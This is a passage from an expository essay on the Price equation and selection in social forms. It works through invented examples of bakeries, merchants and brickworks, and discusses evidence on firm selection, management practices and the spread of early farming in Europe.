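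If the property is membership in form $i$ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and nothing switches from one form to another, the transmission term is zero and the covariance term gives the discrete-time replicator equation. *The Price equation program* (2018) derives the equation this way.

The word "transmission" is misleadingly narrow, because *Price's equation made clear* uses it for all change that does not come from changes in frequency. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, insists that this includes every possible force, even lightning and new sources of food. For institutions, it covers forgetting, corruption, new laws and reform. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies the equation to online communities and calls everything outside selection "stochastic", which would classify a deliberate rewrite of the rules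 as chance.

### A population that gets worse although no form does

A bakery might be run in one of three ways. Day bakeries keep ordinary hours, dawn bakeries start at four, and night bakeries never close. The last column follows from the others.

| Form | Share now | Growth factor | Wellbeing of staff (0–10) | Share next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.474 |
| Dawn | 0.30 | 1.05 | 8 | 0.299 |
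| Night | 0.20 | 1.20 | 5 | 0.227 |

Average wellbeing starts at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.40$, and the average growth factor is 1.055. The covariance between growth and wellbeing is $-0.142$. Dividing it by 1.055 gives a change of $-0.135$, so average wellbeing after one period is about 8.27. Every bakery is run exactly as before, so the average falls only because the kinds of bakery that are worse to work in have become more common.

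The same growth factors can also raise bakers' average welfare. If the three forms had scored 5, 8 and 10, the average would have risen from 6.90 to about 7.03. Whether average welfare rises with fitness depends on the sign of the covariance between them. An optimist has to argue that the covariance is usually positive, perhaps because contented staff work better or because workers leave bad employers. That argument is reasonable for particular industries, but it needs evidence in each case.

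Suppose that every bakery also improves its own conditions by 0.1 per period, for example through better ventilation or a union agreement. This reform makes the transmission term $+0.1$ and shrinks the net fall to about 0.03. An improvement of 0.135 would cancel the fall.

It would do so for only one period. As night bakeries approach half the trade, selection lowers average wellbeing faster, and by the eighth period bakeries would have to improve by about 0.174 to keep the average constant. After that the effect weakens because fewer day bakeries remain to be replaced. If reform continues at 0.1, average wellbeing falls for 17 periods to about 7.5, then recovers and passes its starting point in the thirty-fourth. Selection among three fixed forms can lower the average by at most 3.4 points, from 8.40 to 5, whereas steady reform has no such limit (ignoring that the scale stops at 10). So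 steady reform eventually more than offsets selection in this example, but only if nobody invents a fourth kind of bakery that grows faster still and treats its staff worse, and only if reform doesn't slow the growth of the bakeries that carry it out. If it does, those bakeries lose share to the others, and the selection term cancels part of the gain.

With the bakeries, selection degrades the trait and people counteract it. Biologists are used to the opposite case. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes selection improving a trait while errors of transmission degrade it, until the two balance.

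### Telling the two terms apart

In real cases, one usually sees only the total change, which can be badly misleading, as Nettle (2020) shows in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and measured the complexity of their songs by how unpredictable they were. In one run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but slightly simplified what they heard. In a third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much of what they learned that the songs still became simpler. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection caused the fall in the first run, was absent in the second, and opposed it in the third.

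These simulations show what can happen, and experiments suggest that it does. In a transmission chain, one participant hears a story or learns an invented language and reproduces it for the next, who does the same. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection cannot operate, yet regular grammar and familiar rhythms emerge within a few rounds. Nettle concludes that transmission may shape culture more than selection does. That seems likely for songs. Institutions with written rules should drift less, though they are also much easier to change on purpose.

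The result applies to the history of social forms. If factories became safer over a century, safe factories may have outcompeted dangerous ones, or laws and unions may have made all factories safer even though competition favored dangerous ones. Both explanations fit the same rise in safety, but they predict different outcomes if the laws are repealed.

The split also depends on who counts as whose descendant. If a night bakery adopts the day bakery's rota, the change counts as transmission if it is recorded as the same bakery with changed habits, and as selection if it is recorded as a new day bakery descended from the one it copied. The total change is the same either way. Frank allows a descendant to have several part-ancestors, and Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*, extends the equation to cases where parentage is a matter of degree. Nettle doubts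 that this works in every case. When two people revise an idea together by email, each influences the other repeatedly, and neither is the ancestor.

Martin Nowak, Roger Highfield and the mathematician Matthijs van Veelen criticize the equation as an empty tautology. They compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank, who had used the word "tautology" years earlier, replies that mathematics consists largely of writing the same thing in more useful ways.

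The critics are right that the equation predicts nothing by itself. The forecast of 34 periods for the bakeries came from assuming that the growth factors would stay constant, and Price's algebra offers no reason to believe they would. But Cruyff's rule doesn't divide the score into parts with different causes, and the Price equation does. (One can also split the transmission term again, to follow individuals inside competing groups.)

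### Fisher's theorem and its limits

Growth itself can be the property measured. Setting $z = w$ turns the covariance into a variance, and if forms copy themselves perfectly and keep constant growth factors, the transmission term disappears:

$$\Delta \bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} \ge 0.$$

This is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician Ronald Fisher (no connection with the substitution curve) published in 1930. Average fitness rises whenever forms differ in fitness, and it rises faster the more they differ. But a rise in average fitness does not guarantee a rise in wellbeing. For the bakeries, the average growth factor goes from 1.055 to about 1.060 while average wellbeing falls from 8.40 to 8.27.

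Even the theorem's claim about fitness holds only under certain conditions, one of which is faithful copying, or in biological terms no mutation. Harris (2026) describes the standard biological case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, before revising the theorem for AI systems that design their successors. Most mutations are harmful, so they lower average fitness while selection raises it, and the population's average fitness settles below that of the best available type.

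Copying errors can also change which type does best. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest": a type on a low, broad plateau of fitness can beat one on a high, narrow peak because its imperfect copies still work. Experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed this. Suppose the growth factors don't yet account for failed copies, and that 15% of new night bakeries get the complicated rota wrong and fail, compared with 1% of new dawn bakeries. Multiplying each factor by its success rate gives 1.02 for night bakeries and about 1.04 for dawn bakeries, so the simpler form wins. Many institutions may be common because a mediocre official can run them.

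The other condition is that a form's fitness stays constant as its rivals become more or less common. Suppose dye works on a river can save money by dumping their waste in it. Dumpers always grow two percentage points faster than clean works, but all the works need clean water, and a clean works grows at $0.06 - 0.08x$ a year when a share $x$ of the trade dumps. Since the advantage is always 0.02, dumping takes over along an ordinary logistic curve, while average growth falls from 6% a year to zero. The population ends up less fit than it began, even though selection favoured the fitter form throughout.

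Fisher would not have counted this as a failure of the theorem. On Frank's reading, the theorem concerns only the part of the change that selection causes directly, and Fisher attributed the rest, here the effect of the fouled river, to the environment. The theorem then holds, but it does not guarantee that fitness rises overall.

### Tipping points

The growth of every dye works depended on how common dumping was, but the gap in growth between the two forms stayed the same. When that gap depends on how common a form is, selection is frequency-dependent, and the initial shares can determine which form wins.

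Imagine merchants who use one of two kinds of contract, A and B, and meet trading partners at random. Two merchants with A contracts can do business easily, and their trade grows by 10% a year. Two with B contracts manage 6%. When an A merchant meets a B merchant they can't agree on terms, and such meetings add nothing. If a share $x$ of merchants use A, then A grows at $0.10x$ and B at $0.06(1-x)$, so

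$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,(0.16x - 0.06).$$

The last bracket corresponds to $s$ and changes sign at $x = 0.375$. A spreads if its share starts above that value and dies out if it starts below. Starting from 45%, A reaches 99% after about 83 years. Starting from 30%, it falls to 1% after about 95 years, although everyone would be better off if everyone used it. In both cases the initial gap in growth is only 1.2 percentage points, favouring A in the first and its rival in the second, so an observer would see little change in the first few years.

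Hofbauer and Sigmund use the term "invasion barrier" for the share a newcomer must exceed. They list three possible outcomes for two types under the standard equation, leaving out the trivial case in which the types are always equally fit. One type may win from any starting point, the two may settle into a stable mixture because each does better when rare, or there may be a tipping point, as with the contracts. With three types there may be no winner, since A can displace B, B displace C, and C displace A in an endless cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

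They also prove that in games where both partners always gain equally, as the merchants do, the stable states are exactly the local peaks of average payoff. Average growth among the merchants is $0.10x^2 + 0.06(1-x)^2$, which is lowest at the tipping point and rises in both directions, to 10% if A takes over and 6% if B does. Selection therefore raises average growth from any starting point, but only toward the peak on the same side of the tipping point. A population that has settled on B stays there, a condition economists call lock-in. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory* similarly notes that a strategy can resist invaders without giving the highest payoff.

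Merchants who have settled on the other contract will switch to A only if something outside the equation intervenes. A government could require A contracts in its own purchases, and if that moved more than 37.5% of merchants at once, competition would spread A to the others. Merchants could also stop meeting at random, for example because A merchants clustered in one port. If half of every merchant's dealings were with users of the same contract, the tipping point would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%. At 60%, there would be no tipping point, and A could spread from a handful of users.

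## Selection among firms in markets

The replicator equation takes growth rates as given. A firm's growth rate depends largely on its profit, since a firm that keeps losing money eventually has to close and a profitable one can afford to expand. How well this process works matters to economists because most of their models, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, assume that firms maximise profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Real managers know far less, but the models may still be roughly right if competition removes the firms that get things badly wrong.

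### Profit without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that managers cannot use "maximise profits" as a guide to action. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible results that overlaps with the ranges of others. One plan may have a higher average profit but a greater risk of loss, and it makes no sense to ask which plan is the maximum. Markets, however, select firms by the profits they actually make. Firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

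To show how little foresight selection requires, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving, although none of the travellers knew. If the stations were on another road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, without any driver changing course.

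Alchian's example about wages is closer to real economics. In it, wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Economists in the 1940s were arguing over whether such answers refuted the standard theory of employment. Alchian replied that firms already using fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls even if no firm changes anything. The selection term of the Price equation, published two decades later, describes the same effect.

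Survivors may also just be lucky. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. According to Alchian, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs continued the game. (The usual approximation, that a pair is still playing after $n$ tosses with probability $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, gives about 80 and 8.) So a firm's survival for a hundred years does not prove good management unless one knows how many firms started out with it.

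Alchian believed that real firms act deliberately, copying whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He explained conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets this way. Some firms copy badly and stumble on something better, which others then copy. He paired imitation with heredity, innovation with mutation, and positive profits with natural selection. He had less faith in trial and error, and compared a firm that improves in small steps to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of its own rock, but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound.

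### Friedman's stronger claim and its critics

In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if managers go by habit or hunch. He reasoned that firms that happen to act in ways that maximise returns will prosper and the rest will lose money, so the survivors will behave like profit maximisers. He compared this to a biologist predicting that a tree's leaves will grow densest where there is most light by assuming that each leaf works out how to get the most sun, without believing that it does.

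This does not follow from Alchian's argument. In his account a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, as a runner can win a race in which everybody loafs. Suppose three firms make the same chair for £9, £10 and £11, and the price settles at £9.50. The £9 firm survives. If a better workshop layout would cut the cost to £6 but nobody has tried it, competition does nothing to bring it about. Alchian thought that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting convergence on the optimum. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, observes that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now value the article. Alchian's argument seems to support the evolutionary economists better.

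Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, criticized the biological analogy in 1952. She argued that animals compete because they produce more young than can survive, but firms don't reproduce. New firms appear because people expect to make money from them, so a theory that leaves out motives can't explain where the competition comes from. She also doubted that economists could know the conditions for survival if firms themselves could not. Alchian replied that his theory didn't depend on the analogy, which he had used only for exposition. This answers her objection to the biology but doesn't explain where new competitors come from.

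Sidney Winter's objections, from 1964, are more serious for Friedman's argument. For selection to work, a firm must keep doing whatever made it profitable. If a firm chooses the right output by luck this year and guesses again next year, its growth doesn't make good decisions more common. The profitable firm also has to expand, and its owner may prefer to spend the profits rather than reinvest them. Even when both conditions hold, selection only tests behaviour in circumstances that have occurred. A pricing rule that worked perfectly through twenty years of steady demand may be hopeless under a new tax, yet economists use the assumption of profit maximisation mostly to predict how firms will respond to such changes.

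### The Nelson-Winter model as an algorithm

Winter's first objection explains why routines matter so much in the models he later built with Richard Nelson. Their best-known model of competition gives firm $i$ an amount of capital $K_i$ and a routine that yields $A_i$ units of output per unit of capital. A computer then repeats these steps:

1. Each firm produces with its current routine, so its output is $Q_i = A_iK_i$.
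2. The price $P$ follows from the industry's total output. More output means a lower price.
3. Each firm makes a profit of $PA_i - c - r_i$ per unit of capital, where $c$ is the cost of production and $r_i$ is what it spends on research.
4. Firms search. Spending on innovation buys a chance of drawing a new routine at random, and spending on imitation buys a chance of seeing the best routine now in use. A larger firm has more chances because it spends more.
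5. A firm that finds a better routine adopts it. Otherwise it keeps the one it has.
6. Profits, with some borrowing, pay for new capital. Old capital wears out, and a firm that can't afford to replace it shrinks.

In a simple example that leaves out search, two firms start with 100 units of capital each. One firm's routine yields 1.0 unit of output per unit of capital, and the other's yields 1.2. Customers spend £242 a year in total, whatever the price. A unit of capital costs £1 to buy and £1.16 a year to run and maintain. Total output is 220, so the price is £1.10. The weaker firm loses 6p per unit of capital and shrinks to 94 units, while the stronger one earns 16p per unit and grows to 116. Output rises to 233.2 and the price drops to about £1.04, so the weaker firm then loses 12p per unit and the stronger one earns less than 9p.

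The weaker firm's loss has doubled, although it works as well as it did before. If its rival keeps expanding whenever it makes a profit, the price eventually falls to about 97p, at which the better routine just breaks even. (In the full model, a firm with a large market share holds back because further expansion would lower its own price.) Neither firm has calculated the best output. The result would have been the same if a routine yielding 1.5 had been possible but no firm had drawn it.

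Firms can change the outcome by searching for better routines. If the weaker firm copies the better routine in the first year, the two become equally productive and selection between them stops. In some of Nelson and Winter's simulations, firms that only imitated did better than firms that also paid for innovation, since they got the new routines without the expense. An industry can therefore lose the firms that were raising its productivity. In another model in the same book, firms look for better methods only when their return on capital falls below 16%, so a firm earning more than that with mediocre routines may never look.

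### Why some sociologists look at births and deaths

Nelson and Winter's firms can improve themselves. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought real organisations mostly can't, or not fast enough. In "The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977) they listed obstacles to change: an organisation has sunk money in particular equipment, its managers get limited information, reorganisation upsets whoever benefits from the present arrangement, and laws make it hard to enter a new line of business or leave an old one. They called the result structural inertia. If this inertia is strong, the mix of organisations changes mainly because new people found new kinds while old kinds close, much as species replace one another.

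In 1984 Hannan and Freeman argued that selection itself produces inertia. Customers and lenders prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do that, an organisation has to work in much the same way every day, which makes it hard to change. An organisation that rebuilds its core loses this reliability for a while and becomes as likely to fail as a new one. Inertia therefore makes change slow and dangerous, but not impossible.

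The evidence on whether change endangers organisations is mixed. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) followed about a thousand Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries. A major change raised a newspaper's immediate risk of closing, and the risk then declined, as the theory predicts. But Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac (1996) studied some 600 American liberal arts colleges in the 1970s and 1980s, and found that the many that had started teaching vocational subjects, against the liberal arts tradition, did not suffer for it. Organisations that change may already be in trouble, which would make change look more dangerous than it is.

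Hannan and his colleagues also proposed density dependence, which links births and deaths to the number of organisations of the same form, $N$. The first car makers struggled to convince bankers and customers that theirs was a serious business, and each new firm made the next one's task easier. Later arrivals mostly took one another's customers. A simple version of the founding rate is

$$\ln(\text{founding rate}) = a + bN - cN^2,$$

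with $b$ and $c$ positive, so foundings peak when $N = b/2c$. With $b = 0.02$ and $c = 0.00005$, the peak comes at 200 organisations. The risk of closure follows the opposite curve, falling at first and then rising. Until the turning point, this is a case of frequency dependence in which being common helps.

Researchers have found these curves in many American populations, including labour unions, newspapers, breweries and banks. The interpretation is less certain, because $N$ is only a count and most of these studies did not measure legitimacy. Trond Petersen and Kenneth Koput argued in 1991 that closure rates could fall early on merely because the frailest firms close first. The curve also gives Ford the same weight as a workshop, and it fails to explain why the number of firms often falls later. The United States had more than 200 car makers around 1910 and only a handful by the 1960s,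 while the industry grew enormously.

### Separating improvement from replacement

Economists get round that difficulty by weighting each firm by its size. Let $s_i$ be a firm's share of the industry's workers, $p_i$ its output per worker, and $P$ the industry average (no longer the price). A bar marks the average of two years. Then the change in the industry's productivity is

$$\Delta P = \sum_{\text{stay}}\bar s_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_{\text{stay}}\Delta s_i(\bar p_i-\bar P) + \sum_{\text{enter}}s_i(p_i-\bar P) - \sum_{\text{exit}}s_i(p_i-\bar P).$$

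The four sums measure improvement within surviving firms, reallocation between them, entry, and exit. For example, an industry might consist of these four brickworks:

| Brickworks | Share of workers | Output per worker (£ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, then 55% | 100, then 104 |
| B | 30%, then 25% | 80, then 82 |
| C | 20%, then closes | 60 |
| D | opens with 20% | 80 |

Average productivity rises by 7.7, from 86 to 93.7. Improvement within A and B contributes 2.65, and the shift of workers from B to A contributes 1.05. The entrant D subtracts 1.97 because it is below average, but the closure of C adds 5.97. Replacing C with the more productive D therefore contributes 4.0, more than half of the total improvement.

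The within-firm part corresponds to the transmission term of the Price equation and the rest to selection. Because the unit of analysis is the firm, copying a rival's methods counts as improvement within the firm, so the reallocation term can be small even when selection among routines is strong.

### How strong selection turns out to be

Most business records also give a factory's sales but not its prices, so a factory that charges more looks more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying 11 products that hardly vary, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread, block ice and petrol, for which the US census of manufactures had recorded physical quantities as well as revenue. They used more than 17,000 plant records from five censuses between 1977 and 1997.

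For each plant they calculated physical productivity, such as cubic yards of concrete for a given amount of labour, materials and equipment, and revenue productivity, which measures the same output in dollars. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less. The correlation with price was −0.54 for physical productivity and +0.16 for revenue productivity. They also estimated how much each plant could sell at a given price, which measures the strength of its demand. Plants were more likely to survive if they were efficient or had strong demand, but demand mattered more.

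Foster and colleagues say that selection acts on profitability rather than productivity. An inefficient concrete plant can still be profitable if its nearest rival is an hour away, because concrete sets in the truck. Earlier studies used only revenue, so they mixed the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and understated both. They also underestimated the efficiency of new plants, which charge lower prices than established ones and so earn less revenue for the same output.

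Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured selection among 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and all the American firms were publicly listed. They split each industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and reallocation between them. They then estimated how much of the variation in firms' sales growth could be explained by relative productivity. The table gives the median across industries.

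| Country | Firms | Reallocation's share of productivity growth | Variation in yearly sales growth that productivity accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% |

Selection is no stronger in Britain and the United States, despite their freer markets, than in France and Germany. Lasting differences between firms other than productivity account for much more of the variation in growth. Some of the 14 to 19% that productivity accounts for may not reflect selection. A rush of orders raises a firm's sales and, with the same staff, its measured output per worker, so sales and measured productivity would rise together even if efficiency had no effect on growth.

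The results of Dosi and colleagues count against the idea that a weak yearly effect could decide the outcome over decades, as luck averages out and a steady advantage accumulates. When they averaged growth and productivity over periods of about four years, productivity accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation in growth. Nearly all of the yearly effect came from changes in relative productivity. Firms that were consistently more productive than their rivals grew hardly any faster.

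One suggested explanation for the weak link between productivity and growth is that an industry contains several separate markets. Fiat doesn't compete with Ferrari, so comparing their productivity is little help in predicting which will grow, but an improvement at Fiat still helps it against other makers of small cars. This explanation is plausible but untested. An earlier study, *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi and colleagues, 2010), found even weaker links between productivity and growth in France and Italy, partly because its method attributed the effect of a firm's average productivity to the firm's other lasting characteristics.

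Neither result covers the births and deaths of firms that Hannan and Freeman considered most important. Dosi and his co-authors could not distinguish closed firms from those with missing records. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, found that, among newly founded American firms, higher relative productivity improved the chances of survival but explained only a modest part of which firms closed. Relative profitability had no significant effect. This is hard to reconcile with the findings on concrete and bread, but young firms often lose money while they expand, so early profits may be a poor guide to their viability.

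Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that virtually all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops were branches of national chains. Selection can weaken over time. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that the growth of American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s, so a productive firm expanded less than a similar firm once would have.

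### How bad practices survive

If profits reward good management only loosely, firms should be able to operate for years without adopting methods that would clearly raise their profits. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) tested this among large textile firms in India in *Does Management Matter?*. Many of the firms kept poor records of defects and stored yarn in heaps where workers could not find what they needed. The sample was 28 plants in 17 firms that wove cotton cloth, according to the 2018 working paper by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues.

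A consulting company spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant in the experiment and recommended improvements from a list of 38 practices, such as logging machine breakdowns and holding daily meetings about quality. The researchers had randomly chosen some plants to get four more months of help carrying out the advice. The other plants, the controls, got only the diagnosis. Without random selection, well-run firms might have been the ones that asked for help.

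Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, reports that defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants put the commercial price of their work at about $250,000, so a firm paying in full would have recovered its money within a year. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because they come from very few plants, but the treated firms had also opened more plants within three years.

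J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* attributes firms' failure to adopt better practices earlier to what owners knew and believed. They had usually heard of simple practices such as recording defects but did not think these would raise profits, and they often did not know that less common practices existed. Competition had not forced the badly run firms out either. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of managers' time, which kept better firms from expanding. Owners trusted few people outside the family to run a plant, and the number of male relatives an owner had predicted the size of his firm better than the quality of its management did. In terms of the Nelson-Winter model, search was weak and profits did not turn into growth.

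Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. They report in the published version of *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. The control plants had also dropped many of theirs, and the remaining gap between the two groups was 19.7 percentage points, according to a World Bank blog post by one of the researchers. Many of the practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but hardly any had spread to other firms.

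## Farming and the factory as tests of the idea

The firms discussed so far competed within one system of production, under shared laws and prices. Farming and the factory each replaced a whole system, so they are harder tests of whether selection explains social change. In each case we need to know what varied, how the new form spread, whether it was more productive, and whether its members were better off. The form that spreads most successfully may not be the one that is best for its members, as was the case among the bakeries.

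### What an hour of early farming produced

Archaeologists and economists long supposed that foragers began taking up farming about 11,500 years ago because it gave them more food for the same work. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested this by estimating calories per hour of labour. Nobody recorded the hours of the first farmers, so Bowles used data on later people with similar methods. He had 15 figures for growing cereals by hand, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America in the mid-twentieth century, and five for foraging by groups including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Ache of Paraguay.

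Bowles's method counts storage losses, seed and processing as well as fieldwork. In the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1944, an hour in the maize fields yielded 1.58 kg. Subtracting 10% for storage losses and 5% for seed leaves 1.35 kg, which takes another 2.3 hours to grind with stone tools. The edible part provides about 3,900 kilocalories for 3.3 hours of work, or 1,170 an hour. He raised every farming figure by 8% because the first farmers probably had more land to choose from. This brings the Mexican figure to 1,260, the highest of the 15.

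On average, farming returned 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662, a ratio of 0.63. Adjusting for the delay between planting and eating and for the risk of relying on one or two crops lowers the ratio to 0.58 or 0.59.

The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on only five foraging figures, and the highest, 2,629, is a reconstruction for the prehistoric Great Basin in the western United States. Without that figure the ratio would be 0.73. Five of the 15 farming figures are also higher than the Hadza's. But most of the known biases make farming look better. The farmers in the sample had some metal tools and seed improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers didn't want. It seems fairly safe to conclude that early farming did not generally give a better return on labour, though nobody can say how much worse it was.

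Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. Bowles and Choi (2016), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution*, cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five. Foragers used about 6,000 hectares for a family of that size.

A forager could still gain by planting a little, because planting would replace the least rewarding foraging rather than the average hour of it. By the same reasoning, somebody who farmed nearly full-time would be tempted back to the best of the hunting, so most groups should have settled on a mixture. Bowles and Choi cite data on 870 small-scale societies, mostly recorded around the middle of the twentieth century. About 46% got either at most 15% or at least 85% of their food from farming, and 21% got between 35% and 65%. An even spread would put 30% in each group. So the extremes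 are too common for a simple story of gradual adjustment, though mixed economies were hardly rare. (A sample taken after millennia of contact with farmers may also be a poor guide to the first ones.)

### Shorter people and more children

Skeletons from many regions suggest that early farmers were smaller and sicker than the foragers before them. Bowles noted in New Scientist (2011) that living close to one another and to their animals, rather than poor returns on their work, could have caused this. Differences in ancestry could also explain a change in height, so Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Neolithic people were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected, relative to earlier foragers.

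Signs of disease in bones are harder to interpret. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a scar on a bone shows that the person lived long enough for it to form. Many scarred skeletons in a cemetery may therefore be those of people who survived illnesses that killed others quickly. This possibility weakens the evidence from scars, but it doesn't explain the loss of height as easily.

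Populations still grew after the move to farming. Bowles suggests that settled life made children easier to raise, since parents no longer had to move camp with them. A small difference in growth rates would have been enough for farmers to replace foragers. If farmers' numbers grew by half a percent a year and foragers' numbers held steady, then by the formula for the odds, farmers would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 1,840 years, even if they were shorter and more tired than foragers the whole time.

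### Replacement and conversion in Europe

Farming might have spread because farmers had more descendants or because foragers learned it from them. Ancient DNA can distinguish these two processes, because people inherit genes only from their parents but can learn to farm from anybody. Counts of looms and weavers could not distinguish the corresponding processes for the factory.

In central Anatolia, local foragers took up farming. Michal Feldman and colleagues (2019) estimated that early farmers there drew 80 to 90% of their ancestry from a population represented by a local forager who lived about 15,000 years ago. In most of Europe, farming arrived with migrants whose ancestors had farmed in Anatolia and around the Aegean. Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) studied 180 people from Neolithic and Copper Age Hungary, Germany and Spain, and found that the first farmers in Germany had only a few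 percent of local forager ancestry. The share then rose over many centuries, to around a fifth or more in parts of Germany and Spain.

Britain is the most extreme case. Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) compared 67 Neolithic people with six earlier foragers and found that incoming farmers brought agriculture and mixed very little with the people already there. At the other extreme, Eppie Jones and colleagues (2017) detected no farmer ancestry in foragers in Latvia who had taken up pottery, though farming itself seems to have reached them later.

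So farming spread across much of Europe mainly through differential growth, the narrower and more Darwinian kind of selection. DNA doesn't show what the farmers' advantage was. They may have had more surviving children, or they may have driven foragers off the best land. Bowles mentions both possibilities, and adds that farmers had reason to arm themselves because stored grain and livestock are worth stealing. The later rise in forager ancestry also doesn't show whether foragers joined farming villages by marriage, capture or choice.

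### Why farming may have needed private property

None of this explains why the first farmers started. Foragers typically share a large kill with the whole camp. A forager who planted a field would have had to share the harvest with people who hadn't weeded it, as would-be farmers among the !Kung of Botswana have had to. Farming therefore needed some form of private property, which is hard to apply to wandering game.

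Bowles and Choi model this as a game between two strategies. Two people each bring home something worth $v$. If they fight over an item, the loser suffers a cost $c$, which is greater than $v$. Civic players share, except that they fight anybody they recognise as having refused to share, and they recognise such a person with probability $\delta$. Bourgeois players defend what they have and usually leave other people's goods alone, but with probability $\mu$ they dispute who owns them. It is easier to tell who owns a penned goat than a wild one, so $\mu$ is lower for farming. When a share $\beta$ of the group is Bourgeois, the advantage of being Bourgeois is

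$$\Delta = \tfrac12\big[(1+\mu)v-\delta\big(2v+(1+\mu)c\big)\big]+\beta c\,(\delta+\delta\mu-\mu).$$

Because of the last term, property needs a critical mass of people who respect it, as the merchants' contracts did. If $\delta$ is high enough and $\mu$ low enough, respecting property is the better choice only when enough others do it.

An invented example shows how farming could catch on despite its low returns. Suppose foraging is worth 10 and farming 6, with $c=12$ and $\delta=0.6$, and $\mu$ is 0.5 for wild food and 0.1 for crops. In an all-Bourgeois group each person averages $v-\mu c$, which is 4 from foraging and 4.8 from farming. Farming yields more on average because its owners fight less. It also makes property easier to establish, since the tipping point is 81% Bourgeois among foragers and 63% among farmers. But foragers who all share never fight and average 10 each, so in this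 example a group that moves from sharing to farming ends up with less than half its former average.

Such a move would be rare, which fits the evidence that only about a dozen populations took up farming independently. Bowles and Choi think it began after the climate became warmer and steadier, among foragers who had already settled at rich sites where dwellings and territory were worth defending. In *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015) worked with an earlier version of the model and found that small groups with conservative habits were more likely to make the change, and that farming did not have to be more productive.

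The model's weak point is that archaeologists can seldom tell who had a right to the grain in a granary, even when they can date it. Australia offers suggestive evidence, since its people remained foragers on land well suited to wheat and yams, but it also differed from the early farming regions in other ways. *Spread of the cycles* describes a simpler account, in which returns from foraging fall as a region's population grows, until some farming becomes worthwhile. This account fits the known cases of farmers who went back to foraging, but it fits less well with burial evidence, cited by Bowles and Choi, that the population of the Levant was steady or falling for nearly eight centuries before farming began there.

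Rulers probably did not impose farming. In south-west Asia, domesticated crops appeared about 6,000 years before the first states, so farming's later role in building large states can't explain why it began. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* also infers from house sizes that wealth stayed fairly equal for a long time after farming began.

### Three explanations of the factory

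The factory gave employers control of the working day. Before it, many British workers took materials home or rented a place in a shared workshop, and many took Monday off. In the 1840s a knitting frame worth 120 shillings rented for a shilling a week, a gross return of 43% a year, so its owner hardly cared how hard the knitter worked. Factory employers set the hours and policed behaviour. One cotton mill fined workers in 1805–13 for "Idleness & looking thro' window". These details come from a teaching chapter, UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999).

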